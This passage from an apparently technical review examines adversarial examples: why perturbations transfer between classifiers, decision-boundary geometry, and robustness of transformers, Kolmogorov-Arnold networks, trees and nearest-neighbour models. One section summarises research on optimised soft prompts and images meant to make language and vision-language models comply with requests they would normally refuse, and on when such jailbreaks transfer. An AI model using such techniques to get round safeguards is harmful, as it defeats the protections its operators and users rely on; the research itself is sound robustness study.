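They then tested attacks made for one kind of classifier on other kinds. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits perturbed for a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Error rates ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% for the neural network, the hardest to fool, and from 47.20% to 89.29% for decision trees, the easiest, depending on which classifier the attack was made for. A majority vote of all five classifiers misclassified up to 44.14%.

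These rates aren't a fair way to rank the sources. The attack on decision trees produced perturbations about a tenth as large as the others, so they were less likely to fool other models. The rates also include digits that the target would have misclassified anyway. But the experiment did show that an attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model they face. Papernot and his co-authors trained logistic regression models to imitate classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Attacks on the imitations then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

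### Any wrong label, or a chosen one?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested on ImageNet whether attacks transfer between models. They took 100 photographs that five convolutional networks all classified correctly: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For targeted attacks, they chose target labels very different in meaning from the true ones. The table gives the range of success rates on a network that the attacker had not used to make the attack.

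| Aim of the attack | Made on one network | Made on the other four together |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| One chosen label | 0–4% | 11–46% |

Attacks built on a single network usually fooled another network, but almost never made it output the label the attacker chose. Attacks that had to work on four networks at once produced the chosen label on another network much more often. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were the hardest to target, perhaps because when a ResNet was the target, the four networks used to build the attack included at least two other ResNets.

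The perturbations were large. For attacks on one network, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, whereas the now-standard L∞ limit of 8 keeps it at or below 8. Perturbations below 2 on the same measure fooled the source network but transferred poorly. Image damage doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Gaussian noise fooled the networks far less often and never produced the chosen label.

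An attack that aims for a chosen label is harder to transfer because it has to end inside one of 1,000 regions, and the location of that region may differ between the two networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that with two classes there is only one wrong label. An attack on a malware detector therefore only needs to leave the "malicious" region.

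Later methods narrowed the gap. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) uses a separately trained network to generate targeted perturbations and reports that 47.07% of them transferred from VGG19 to ResNet50.

### Aligned boundaries, unaligned gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because different models learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with another's. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angle between the gradients of different ImageNet networks at the same image, and found that the gradients were almost perpendicular.

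Yet when they plotted the networks' boundaries around one photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, the boundaries nearly coincided. All five networks stopped giving the right answer at similar distances from the photograph.

The condition Lc > m helps explain this. If a perturbation is 30 times as long as the target's margin, it needs a cosine of only about 0.033 to cross a flat boundary. An ImageNet network typically takes 150,528 input values, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would look close to zero, but it is about 19 times the typical value for random directions and large enough for the attack in this example to transfer.

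Boundaries also curve, so the gradient at an image may be a poor guide to the boundary farther away, where a large perturbation would cross it. The convolutional networks in *FlyHack* had slightly opposed gradients, with an average cosine similarity of −0.08, but half the fixed-budget attacks still transferred between them.

### Counting shared directions

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many independent directions two models share. Their method starts from a fact about perpendicular vectors. If several of them each make a cosine of at least α with the gradient, the squares of those cosines can't add up to more than 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. The largest possible number of such vectors is therefore

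k = 1/α², rounded down

or the number of input dimensions, if that is smaller. They spread k perpendicular perturbations evenly around the gradient, like the ribs of an umbrella around its handle, and checked which ones changed the label.

For two fully connected MNIST networks and perturbations of L2 length 5, an average of 44.28 directions per digit fooled the source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random perturbations of the same length, drawn from the space these directions span, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, 15.18 directions fooled the source, and only 2.24 of them also fooled the target.

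These counts reflect the boundary's distance more than its shape. If a boundary is flat and lies at distance m, a perturbation of length ε crosses it whenever its cosine with the shortest route is at least m/ε. The method then finds (ε/m)² mutually perpendicular directions that cross the boundary, or about 44 when ε = 5 and m = 0.75. Paiton and colleagues' 50 directions are stronger evidence of a bent boundary, because all but the first are perpendicular to the direction of the nearest crossing.

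### The distance between two boundaries

A more direct comparison follows a straight line from an input and records where each model changes its label. If d_v(f, x) is the distance from x to the boundary of model f in direction v, the distance between two models' boundaries in that direction is

| d_v(f₁, x) − d_v(f₂, x) |

If moving an input along a line changes one model's label at a distance of 1.6 and the other's at 1.9, the boundaries are 0.3 apart along that line. A perturbation of length 1.7 in that direction fools only the first model, and one of length 2 fools both, provided neither model returns to the correct label in between.

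Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, on MNIST and on a set of Android apps that included malware. They measured from each input in three directions: along an attack on one of the models, towards the nearest test example of another class, and towards a random input with another label. In most cases, two models' boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the input. For example, in the direction of another digit, the logistic regression's boundary was a distance of about 4 from the input, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary.

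The support vector machine was an exception. In the directions that fooled it, the other models' boundaries were much farther from its own. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their version of the model, which trains a separate classifier for each of the ten classes.

They also compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. In attack directions, the average distance between the boundaries grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The source network's boundary lay about 1.64 from the image, so a typical attack needed a length of about 2.3 to fool both networks, well below the limit of 5. They concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary. That was reasonable in 2017, but Paiton and colleagues measured networks trained on multi-step attacks and found boundaries several times farther from the images.

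### When the data cause transfer, and when they prevent it

Some perturbations fool several models even though no model was used to compute them. Tramèr and colleagues took MNIST 3s and 7s, computed the average image of each class, and moved every digit a distance of 4 towards the other class's average. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model (whose score also uses products of pairs of pixels), from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. People could still read the digits, although the other digit was faintly visible over some of them.

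They proved that such a perturbation fools any accurate classifier that meets two conditions. First, the classifier's final weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in its representation. Second, its layers must turn a shift between the average images into a similar shift in that representation. The convolutional network did not meet the second condition, which fits with its smaller loss of accuracy.

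Despite this, two accurate but fragile models do not always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample from the same 3s and 7s, on which over 60% of attacks had transferred between the linear and quadratic models. They changed two pixels in the centre of every image and allowed pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

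The product of the two pixels now identifies the class perfectly, but neither pixel is informative on its own. The quadratic model relies on this product, while the linear model can't compute it and so still uses the shape of the digit. An attacker fools the quadratic model by changing the two pixels so that their product has the wrong sign, and fools the linear model with a faint pattern over the whole image. Neither attack works on the other model, although both models are accurate and easy to fool. To fool both, the attacker has to add the two perturbations.

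Ilyas and colleagues' work on non-robust features offers one reason why transfer is still common. Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Stevinson and colleagues found that the way a network packs features together can also affect transfer. The two-pixel task shows that training on the same data isn't enough for transfer if the models can use different parts of it.

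### Architecture, training data or robustness?

Architecture and training data usually vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They attacked each detector in two ways with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other 59.

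The effect of what the models shared depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, sharing the exact architecture had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22.34 percentage points. The other attack was designed to produce perturbations that went past the boundary by a set amount and still worked after small rotations, shifts and noise. With that attack, shared pretraining raised the success rate by 21.25 points and shared training images raised it by 19.03. Perhaps an attack that has to work despite such changes relies less on the details of one architecture, though the experiment didn't test this.

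Average transfer was low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. But for 64.48% of images, at least one perturbation from the whole collection fooled the target, even after Mamede and colleagues excluded substitutes with the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. An attacker couldn't know in advance which perturbation would work, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than a realistic success rate.

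Whether two models have been adversarially trained can matter more to transfer than whether they share an architecture. Wang and colleagues report that attacks transfer weakly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained model of the same architecture, but can transfer more easily between adversarially trained models of different architectures. Adversarial training may leave models with fewer patterns to rely on, and therefore with more similar weaknesses. Attacks also transferred between defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. At a perturbation size of 4/255, attacks made on one such defence succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average. All of these defences used the same classifier, which probably helped the attacks transfer, although the researchers note that transfer from weak cleaning methods to strong ones stayed low.

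Transfer can also be very rare. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* reports a transfer rate of 0.6% between two convolutional networks for election systems, even with a definition that counts ordinary errors.

### The same function in different coordinates

All the attacks so far change the input. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that change a network's internal activations instead. They hypothesize that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations can transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

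Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function. Network A turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and computes its score as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B stores the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its final weights are Qᵀw. Its score is

(Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The matrix cancels, so the two networks give every input the same score and have the same decision boundary. Any perturbation of the input therefore changes both networks' scores by the same amount.

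If the attacker instead adds a vector δ directly to the representation, network A's score changes by w · δ and network B's changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). Q no longer cancels, so the two changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w.

Suppose, for example, that network A represents an image as (0.5, 0.2) and uses only the first number as its score. Network B stores the numbers in the opposite order, as (0.2, 0.5), and uses the second, so both scores are 0.5. Adding (−0.6, 0) to network A's representation lowers its score to −0.1, which changes its label. Adding the same vector to network B's representation gives (−0.4, 0.5), and its score is still 0.5.

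To find out how much harm usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. With an L2 budget, the most harmful change to network A's representation points along w. The share of that harm that reaches network B is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. Its average is exactly zero, because the attack is as likely to raise network B's score as to lower it. Ignoring the sign, the average size of R for large H is about

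√( 2 / (πH) )

For a representation with H = 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3 8B, the value is √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. The attack typically has about 1.2% of its original effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction.

Large transfers are rarer still. The proof bounds the probability that R is at least t in size by 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 4,096, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect is below 3 in a billion. Only this probability falls exponentially with H, although the paper describes the harm itself as falling that fast. The average size of R falls in proportion to 1/√H, so quadrupling H halves it.

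### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. The networks reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers then used one, three, five or seven of them to search for a single perturbation that would move 20 images of one class into another chosen class.

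Perturbations added to the images worked about as well on the unseen networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly worse. Perturbations added to the activations of an inner layer still fooled the attacked networks but had much less effect on the others. Those added at the earliest layer tested sometimes transferred, possibly because the networks' representations hadn't yet diverged much. Attacking more networks at once made no clear difference, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' results with ensembles.

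The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in the L∞ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about eight times the usual budget, so the input results are weak evidence about small perturbations. The large budgets matter less for the comparison between attacks on inputs and attacks on inner layers, because both kinds worked on their source networks.

Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts to try to make language models comply with requests they would normally refuse. A language model converts each token to a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of vectors, 80 in this study, that a researcher optimises directly and that need not match any words. The study tested eight models in three groups. Models within a group had the same vector length, so a soft prompt made for one could be given to another. Soft prompts that worked on one model almost always failed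 on the others. However, Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation that the method was unstable and often failed even on the model the prompt was made for. Zou and colleagues had shown in 2023 that attacks made of ordinary text do transfer between language models.

The soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with about 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave 13 such models. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other copies as on the one they were made for. The copies' representations of the same text had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

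Centred kernel alignment, a second measure of similarity, compares the pattern of similarities between inputs within each model, so rotating one model's representation doesn't change the score. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99, but attacks on their representations still mostly failed to transfer. The proof would predict this if the models organise texts alike but use different coordinates. Attacks did transfer between the fine-tuned copies, but these share nearly all their weights, so the result can't prove that aligned representations alone are enough.

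### Images given to language models

The hypothesis grew out of a puzzle about vision-language models, which take both images and text. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues reported that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests didn't work on others.

Gupta and colleagues first tested text attacks on 16 of these models. They optimised each piece of text on two models and tried it on the other 14, without any image. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were often higher when the target had the same underlying language model. The choice of image encoder made little difference, as expected, because the attacks didn't include an image.

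Images reach the language model through an adapter, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. Each vision-language model learns its own adapter, and Gupta and colleagues found that the adapters' outputs for the same image weren't alike in any pair they compared. When they bypassed the adapter and optimised the vectors fed to the language model against that model alone, the attacks transferred. They conclude that an image acts on the language model like a change to its representation.

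The analogy is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. If two vision-language models computed the same function of their input images, a perturbed image would affect both equally, even if their adapters differed. The failures therefore suggest that the models respond differently to these unusual images. Differing adapters may well cause this, but a change of coordinates alone wouldn't.

Some image attacks do transfer. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier ones that transferred when the aim was narrower than overriding a model's instructions for any request. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images altered using several public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, also misled closed commercial models about what the pictures showed. The paper attributes this to perturbations that change the image's apparent meaning, and predicts that they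 will work on any model whose visual representation resembles CLIP's. This result contradicts a general rule that image attacks don't transfer between such models, but it is consistent with the idea that aligned representations help transfer. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Gupta and colleagues' experiments yet.

### What two boundaries need to have in common

For an input attack to transfer, the target model's decision boundary only has to lie between the original input and the perturbed one. The two models' boundaries can differ almost everywhere else.

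Attacks can transfer between models whose decision boundaries differ in curvature. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the linear model's boundary was flat and the quadratic model's was generally curved, yet most attacks on unaltered images of 3s and 7s transferred between them.

Models' decision boundaries can also differ more farther from the data. When Liu and colleagues moved an image of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient, all three of their ResNets first mistook it for an orange, but at greater distances even the ResNets disagreed. VGG-16 also had a small hole in the region where it recognised the fish, and an attack that landed there would fool VGG-16 but none of the other networks.

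Even if two models have identical boundaries, their representations may not match, as networks A and B show. A researcher who finds a direction in one network's activations that moves images towards "taxi" can't expect the same direction to do so in another network, however well input attacks transfer between the two.

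## Do findings from convolutional networks hold for other classifiers?

Most published measurements of decision boundaries come from convolutional image classifiers. Other classifiers compute their scores differently, and some, such as decision trees, have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Attacking one model of each kind isn't enough to show whether a finding carries over, because models with different architectures usually differ in other ways too.

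### What a fair comparison holds constant

Ideally, two models being compared would differ only in architecture. They should learn from the same data, since networks pick up whichever fragile patterns their training images contain. They should also be similar in size and in accuracy on ordinary images. Ordinary accuracy matters because robust accuracy counts any image the model misclassified before the attack as a failure, so a model with 79% ordinary accuracy can't score above 79%.

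A comparison of a convolutional network with another classifier should use the same attack, norm and perturbation budget for both. The attack also has to be strong enough for both, because masked gradients can make either model look robust when it isn't.

The training recipe is harder to match. It includes the method for updating the weights, the number of epochs and the augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and distortions). A recipe tuned for one architecture may train another badly, but if each model gets its own recipe, any difference between them could come from the recipe rather than the architecture.

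A comparison also needs several training runs of each architecture. Two models that each classify 90 of 100 test images correctly may disagree on as many as 20. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists the random starting weights and the order of the training images among the causes of such disagreements. With only one run of each architecture, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between architectures is larger than the usual variation between runs.

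### The dispute over vision transformers

Early studies by Shao and colleagues and by Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights to a transformer with about 86 million, and had used different training methods for the two.

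One study compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. Both trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and their ordinary accuracies were 76.9% and 76.8%. With an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale, AutoAttack reduced the transformer's accuracy to 22.1% and the ResNet's to 17.8%. At 4/255, both networks scored 0%, so the boundary lay within four steps of essentially every image that either network had classified correctly.

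Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both networks on perturbations of up to 4/255. The ResNet did worse until they replaced its ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use.

| Network | Activation function | No attack | 100-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
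| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The GELU is an activation function, so it is part of the network, although Bai and colleagues describe it as part of the transformer's training recipe. Their result is therefore better evidence that the transformer's advantage didn't require attention (the operation that mixes information between patches) than that the advantage came from training.

Robustness also depended on the training recipe. At first, adversarial training left DeiT-S with only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because it combined attacked images with strong augmentation. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44%. The first result alone might have suggested that adversarial training doesn't work on transformers.

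No single training recipe suited both networks. The transformer's usual optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse. The ResNet's recipe worked on DeiT-S but reduced its accuracy under the 100-step attack to 31.9%, about the same as the original ResNet's 32.26%. Depending on the recipe, the same transformer could appear much more robust than a ReLU ResNet or only about as robust.

The clearest example of a training difference being mistaken for an architectural one involves an attack that pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of an image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack, while the ResNet kept 19.7%. However, DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation and the ResNet with none. Training the ResNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and a second kind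 of augmentation brought it to 52.4%.

These experiments provide stronger evidence about robustness scores than about decision boundaries, since two networks can have the same robust accuracy but differently shaped boundaries. Bai and colleagues also found that transformers still outperformed convolutional networks on unusual photographs, such as corrupted or restyled ones, and attributed this to the attention-based design.

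Newer image models built from state-space layers, which pass a running summary along the sequence of image patches, raise the same problem. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that one of them, VMamba, resisted attacks better than transformers did. Showing that the architecture caused the difference would require comparing models trained the same way.

### A nearby boundary that is hard to find

Transformers are often underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their predicted probabilities imply. Inputs classified with low confidence are usually close to the decision boundary, yet one-step attacks need larger perturbations to fool transformers than to fool convolutional networks. In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how transformers can be both underconfident and harder to fool with these attacks.

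They moved each ImageNet photograph in a straight line along the sign of the gradient, in 50 equal steps up to a change of 0.05 per value. At each step they recorded z, the representation in the last layer before the class scores, and computed the angle between successive movements:

θₙ = angle between zₙ − zₙ₋₁ and zₙ₊₁ − zₙ

If z moves in a straight line, every angle is zero. In two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, z's direction changed little. In two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, it changed sharply over the first few steps for many images, after which z moved in a nearly straight line.

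Attention helps explain the bend because it multiplies parts of the image by other parts. In the simplest case, with a single number x, the product is x², and adding p to x changes it by 2xp + p². That change depends on x and isn't proportional to p. A convolution is linear, so a perturbation changes its output by the same amount whatever the image, and doubling the perturbation doubles the change.

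Images with a sharp initial turn also kept their labels more often under a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.001 or 0.002. But when Kim and colleagues added random noise to an image before computing a new gradient, its representation moved in a nearly straight line and soon reached the boundary. They conclude that the boundary had been close all along and that the original gradient led the attack along an indirect path.

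This would make the problem a mild form of gradient masking. The evidence is suggestive, but the noise had a typical size of 0.05 per value, at least 25 times the budgets in the ten-step attack. The inference is sound if the boundary is flat, because noise of that size then barely changes the distance to it. Otherwise, the noisy image may be near a part of the boundary that is far from the original image. Bai and colleagues' AutoAttack results support the inference, since they show that the boundary is within 4/255 of nearly every image for a different transformer.

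A decision boundary can be flat even when the path through the representation is curved. The last layer computes the gap between two logits as w · z plus a constant, where z is the representation and w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If z curves only in directions perpendicular to w, the gap still changes linearly. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the boundary's curvature, so their results don't show whether it is as flat near a transformer's inputs as Fawzi and colleagues found it to be in LeNet and NiN.

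Transformers and convolutional networks also don't differ consistently in whether their paths bend. ConvNeXt-Tiny is convolutional but borrows the GELU and layer normalisation from transformers, and it behaved like a transformer. DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, also behaved like one, but a version trained to imitate a convolutional network's outputs behaved more like a convolutional network. Kim and colleagues left the effect of training recipes to later work.

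One effect of adversarial training does seem to hold in both convolutional networks and transformers. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) used a similar angle to measure how a network's representation moves from frame to frame of a video. Adversarial training straightened these paths in both kinds of network when they were trained to recognise objects. It didn't in networks trained for segmentation, which label every pixel, so their output must follow each movement. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the angle describes the path of the representation, and the decision boundary might bend quite differently.

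### Do different networks learn the same regions?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared decision regions more directly. They took the plane through three training images, coloured each point by the label a network gave it, and repeated this for other networks. The share of points that two networks label the same way measures how similar their regions are.

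Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. Runs of the same architecture from different random starts produced very similar ones, especially for wide networks. According to Somepalli and colleagues, very narrow and very wide networks both had reproducible boundaries and relatively few regions. But at intermediate widths, near the point where a network can just fit its training data, the regions broke into many small pieces that differed from run to run.

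This is compatible with Paiton and colleagues' conclusion in 2026 that training affects the boundary more than architecture does, because the two studies examined different things. Paiton and colleagues measured how far the boundary lay from single test images, in the directions where it was closest, and how much it curved there. Somepalli and colleagues looked at which labels fill the space between images. Two networks could both have a boundary 0.1 from a photograph of a cat and still differ in where the label changes from "cat" to another class between that photograph and one of a truck.

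Somepalli and colleagues also compared a wider range of models, including transformers, while Paiton and colleagues compared only two residual networks. Comparing more varied models could show larger effects of architecture on distance as well.

### How much boundary is there?

Burfitt and colleagues measured the volume of the decision boundary. The boundary of a classifier with 3,072 inputs has 3,071 dimensions, and its volume is the equivalent of the area of an ordinary surface. A boundary that twists back and forth has more volume than a smooth one in the same region. They expected networks whose boundaries had less volume to be more accurate on new images.

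Nobody can compute this volume directly for a deep network. Burfitt and colleagues used a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 for the layer of space within a distance ε of a smooth surface. When ε is small,

volume of the layer ≈ 2ε × volume of the surface

so a network with twice as much boundary has a layer about twice as large. To estimate the layer, they drew 100,000 random points from a chosen region and attacked each one with a single gradient sign step of size ε. The share of points whose label changed is an estimate of the share of the region that lies within ε of the boundary. It tends to be too low, because the attack can miss.

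This works in high dimensions because the sampling error depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions. If 10% of the 100,000 points are near the boundary, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, whether the points have two dimensions or, like the images, 3,072.

They sampled two regions. The first consisted of small cubes around training images. For the second, they paired training images with different labels, used binary search to find a boundary point between each pair, and sampled a cube around that point. The results show how much of the boundary lies near the data and how much it twists between classes. They also sampled the whole input space but left out those results, which were noisier.

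The gradient sign method measures distance in the L∞ norm, but Weyl's formula uses L2. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two distances is nearly constant for a random flat boundary in high dimensions. They give the ratio of L2 to L∞ as about 0.8, which can't be right because an L2 distance is never smaller than the L∞ distance to the same surface. A factor of √n seems to be missing, which would make the ratio about 44 for CIFAR-10. A missing constant doesn't affect comparisons between networks, but the assumption that the boundary is random might. In the linear example in the first section, two classifiers with the same L2 margin had L∞ margins that differed by a factor of 55.

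Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units during training to reduce overfitting. They applied it to the last hidden layer at rates from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks from different random starts at each rate.

In convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, the volume near training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the volume was lowest at rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3. But the volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. According to the paper's abstract, boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy. At best, this is loosely true, and only for the volume near training images.

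The pattern was less consistent in fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. On MNIST, the volume near training images was again lowest around the best dropout rate, but the volume between classes fell with one optimiser and rose with another. On Fashion MNIST, the volume near training images fell steadily, and accuracy was highest at a maximum of the volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks, each at a minimum of the volume between classes.

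Burfitt and colleagues think these results follow a common rule, with the best accuracy occurring where one of the two measures reaches a maximum or minimum. This rule is easy to satisfy, particularly with noisy data, because it accepts either extreme of either measure. Burfitt and colleagues also suggest that the simpler relationship appears when an architecture suits its data, as convolutions suit images.

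Their experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture, however. The fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST had only one hidden layer, and dropout acted on all of it, whereas in the convolutional networks dropout didn't act on the convolutional layers. Burfitt and colleagues also trained for more epochs at higher dropout rates in every convolutional experiment, but in only two of the four fully connected ones. Some of the instability could come from these differences.

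The measure also covers a wider region around each image than attackers use. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, a typical sampled point was at an L2 distance of about 1.6 from its training image, while the nearest boundary of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is roughly 0.1 from a test image. A network could therefore have little boundary in the wider region and still be easy to fool.

### Networks that learn curves

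A Kolmogorov-Arnold network replaces the single weight on each connection with a learned curve, built from short polynomial pieces. A unit that receives inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

where training determines the shape of each φ. Because each curve depends on one number and can be smooth, some researchers expected these networks to have smoother boundaries and to resist attacks better. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested the second expectation on networks with roughly matched numbers of weights. The table gives accuracy for their largest models, with L∞ budgets of 32/255 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

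| Network | Data | No attack | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Kolmogorov-Arnold | MNIST | 94.54% | 37.83% | 1.64% | 0.00% |
| Fully connected, ordinary | MNIST | 97.47% | 9.57% | 4.78% | 0.05% |
| Convolutional, Kolmogorov-Arnold | MNIST | 99.52% | 84.72% | 31.28% | 18.89% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | MNIST | 99.49% | 55.87% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
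| Convolutional, Kolmogorov-Arnold | CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 0.85% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 79.26% | 1.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Alter and colleagues conclude that large Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are markedly more resilient to adversarial attacks, but for the fully connected ones this holds only against some weaker attacks. AutoAttack fooled them on every image in all three datasets, so a decision boundary lay within the allowed perturbation of every image, and the weaker attacks had failed to find it.

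The convolutional result on MNIST is more convincing, because the two networks were equally accurate and one still classified nearly a fifth of the images correctly under the strongest attack. That advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. On street numbers and a small subset of ImageNet, neither kind of network kept more than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The experiments measured accuracy and not the shape of the boundary, so the idea that learned curves produce smoother boundaries remains a conjecture.

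Attacks also transferred between the two kinds of network. On MNIST, perturbations made for a small, ordinary fully connected network fooled the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on 49% to 81% of images, depending on their size.

### Boxes with flat sides

A decision tree tests one feature of the input at a time, such as whether pixel 12 is brighter than 0.6, and gives the same label to all inputs with the same test results. Those inputs fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes of the input space. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, adds up the scores of many trees, which divides the space into many smaller boxes.

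The score is constant within a box, so the gradient is zero and the linear estimate of the margin is infinite, as it is for a model that rounds its inputs. The curvature formulas are no more useful, because the sides are flat and the boundary bends only at sharp edges.

For a single tree, an attacker can compute the margin exactly by checking every box with a different label. For example, one such box might require pixel 12 to be above 0.6 and pixel 80 to be below 0.3. If the image has values of 0.5 and 0.34, the first pixel has to rise by 0.1 and the second has to fall by 0.04. The distance to the box is 0.1 in the L∞ norm, which takes the larger change, and about 0.108 in the L2 norm. The nearest point lies on an edge where two sides of the box meet, so the shortest perturbation isn't perpendicular to either side, unlike the shortest route to a smooth boundary.

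An ensemble of trees has far too many boxes to check one by one, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 how to find the smallest successful perturbation by writing each tree's tests as constraints in an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. On handwritten digits, both random forests and boosted trees (which are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it) were extremely easy to fool. A model can therefore have a decision boundary close to its inputs without having gradients, layers or a nearly linear response.

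A version of adversarial training also made the boosted model harder to fool, without reducing its accuracy. Kantchelian et al. added successful attacks to the training set before each new tree. Image networks usually lose some ordinary accuracy when trained adversarially, but the digit task was much easier than ImageNet or CIFAR-10, which may explain the difference better than the use of trees does.

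### Copying the nearest example

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the closest training image, so under the L2 norm its boundary consists of flat pieces, each halfway between two training images with different labels.

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the margin of a training image is at least half the distance to the nearest training image of another class, because any shorter perturbation leaves the input closer to the original image than to any image of another class. Burfitt and colleagues report that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.22 apart in the L∞ norm. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses this norm therefore has a margin of at least 0.11 at every training image. This is about 28 steps on the 8-bit scale, whereas ordinary networks fail at 8 steps or fewer.

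The training images alone therefore don't force an ordinary network's decision boundary to lie close to them. But the guarantee covers only images the classifier has stored, and nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare pixels label fewer than half of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Because they are so much less accurate than ordinary networks, their wide margins don't show that a useful classifier could have them too.

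### Tests on people

Researchers can test people only for transfer, by making a perturbation using neural networks and seeing whether it changes what people report. They can't compute a gradient for a person or measure a person's margin, because people have no weights that a researcher can inspect.

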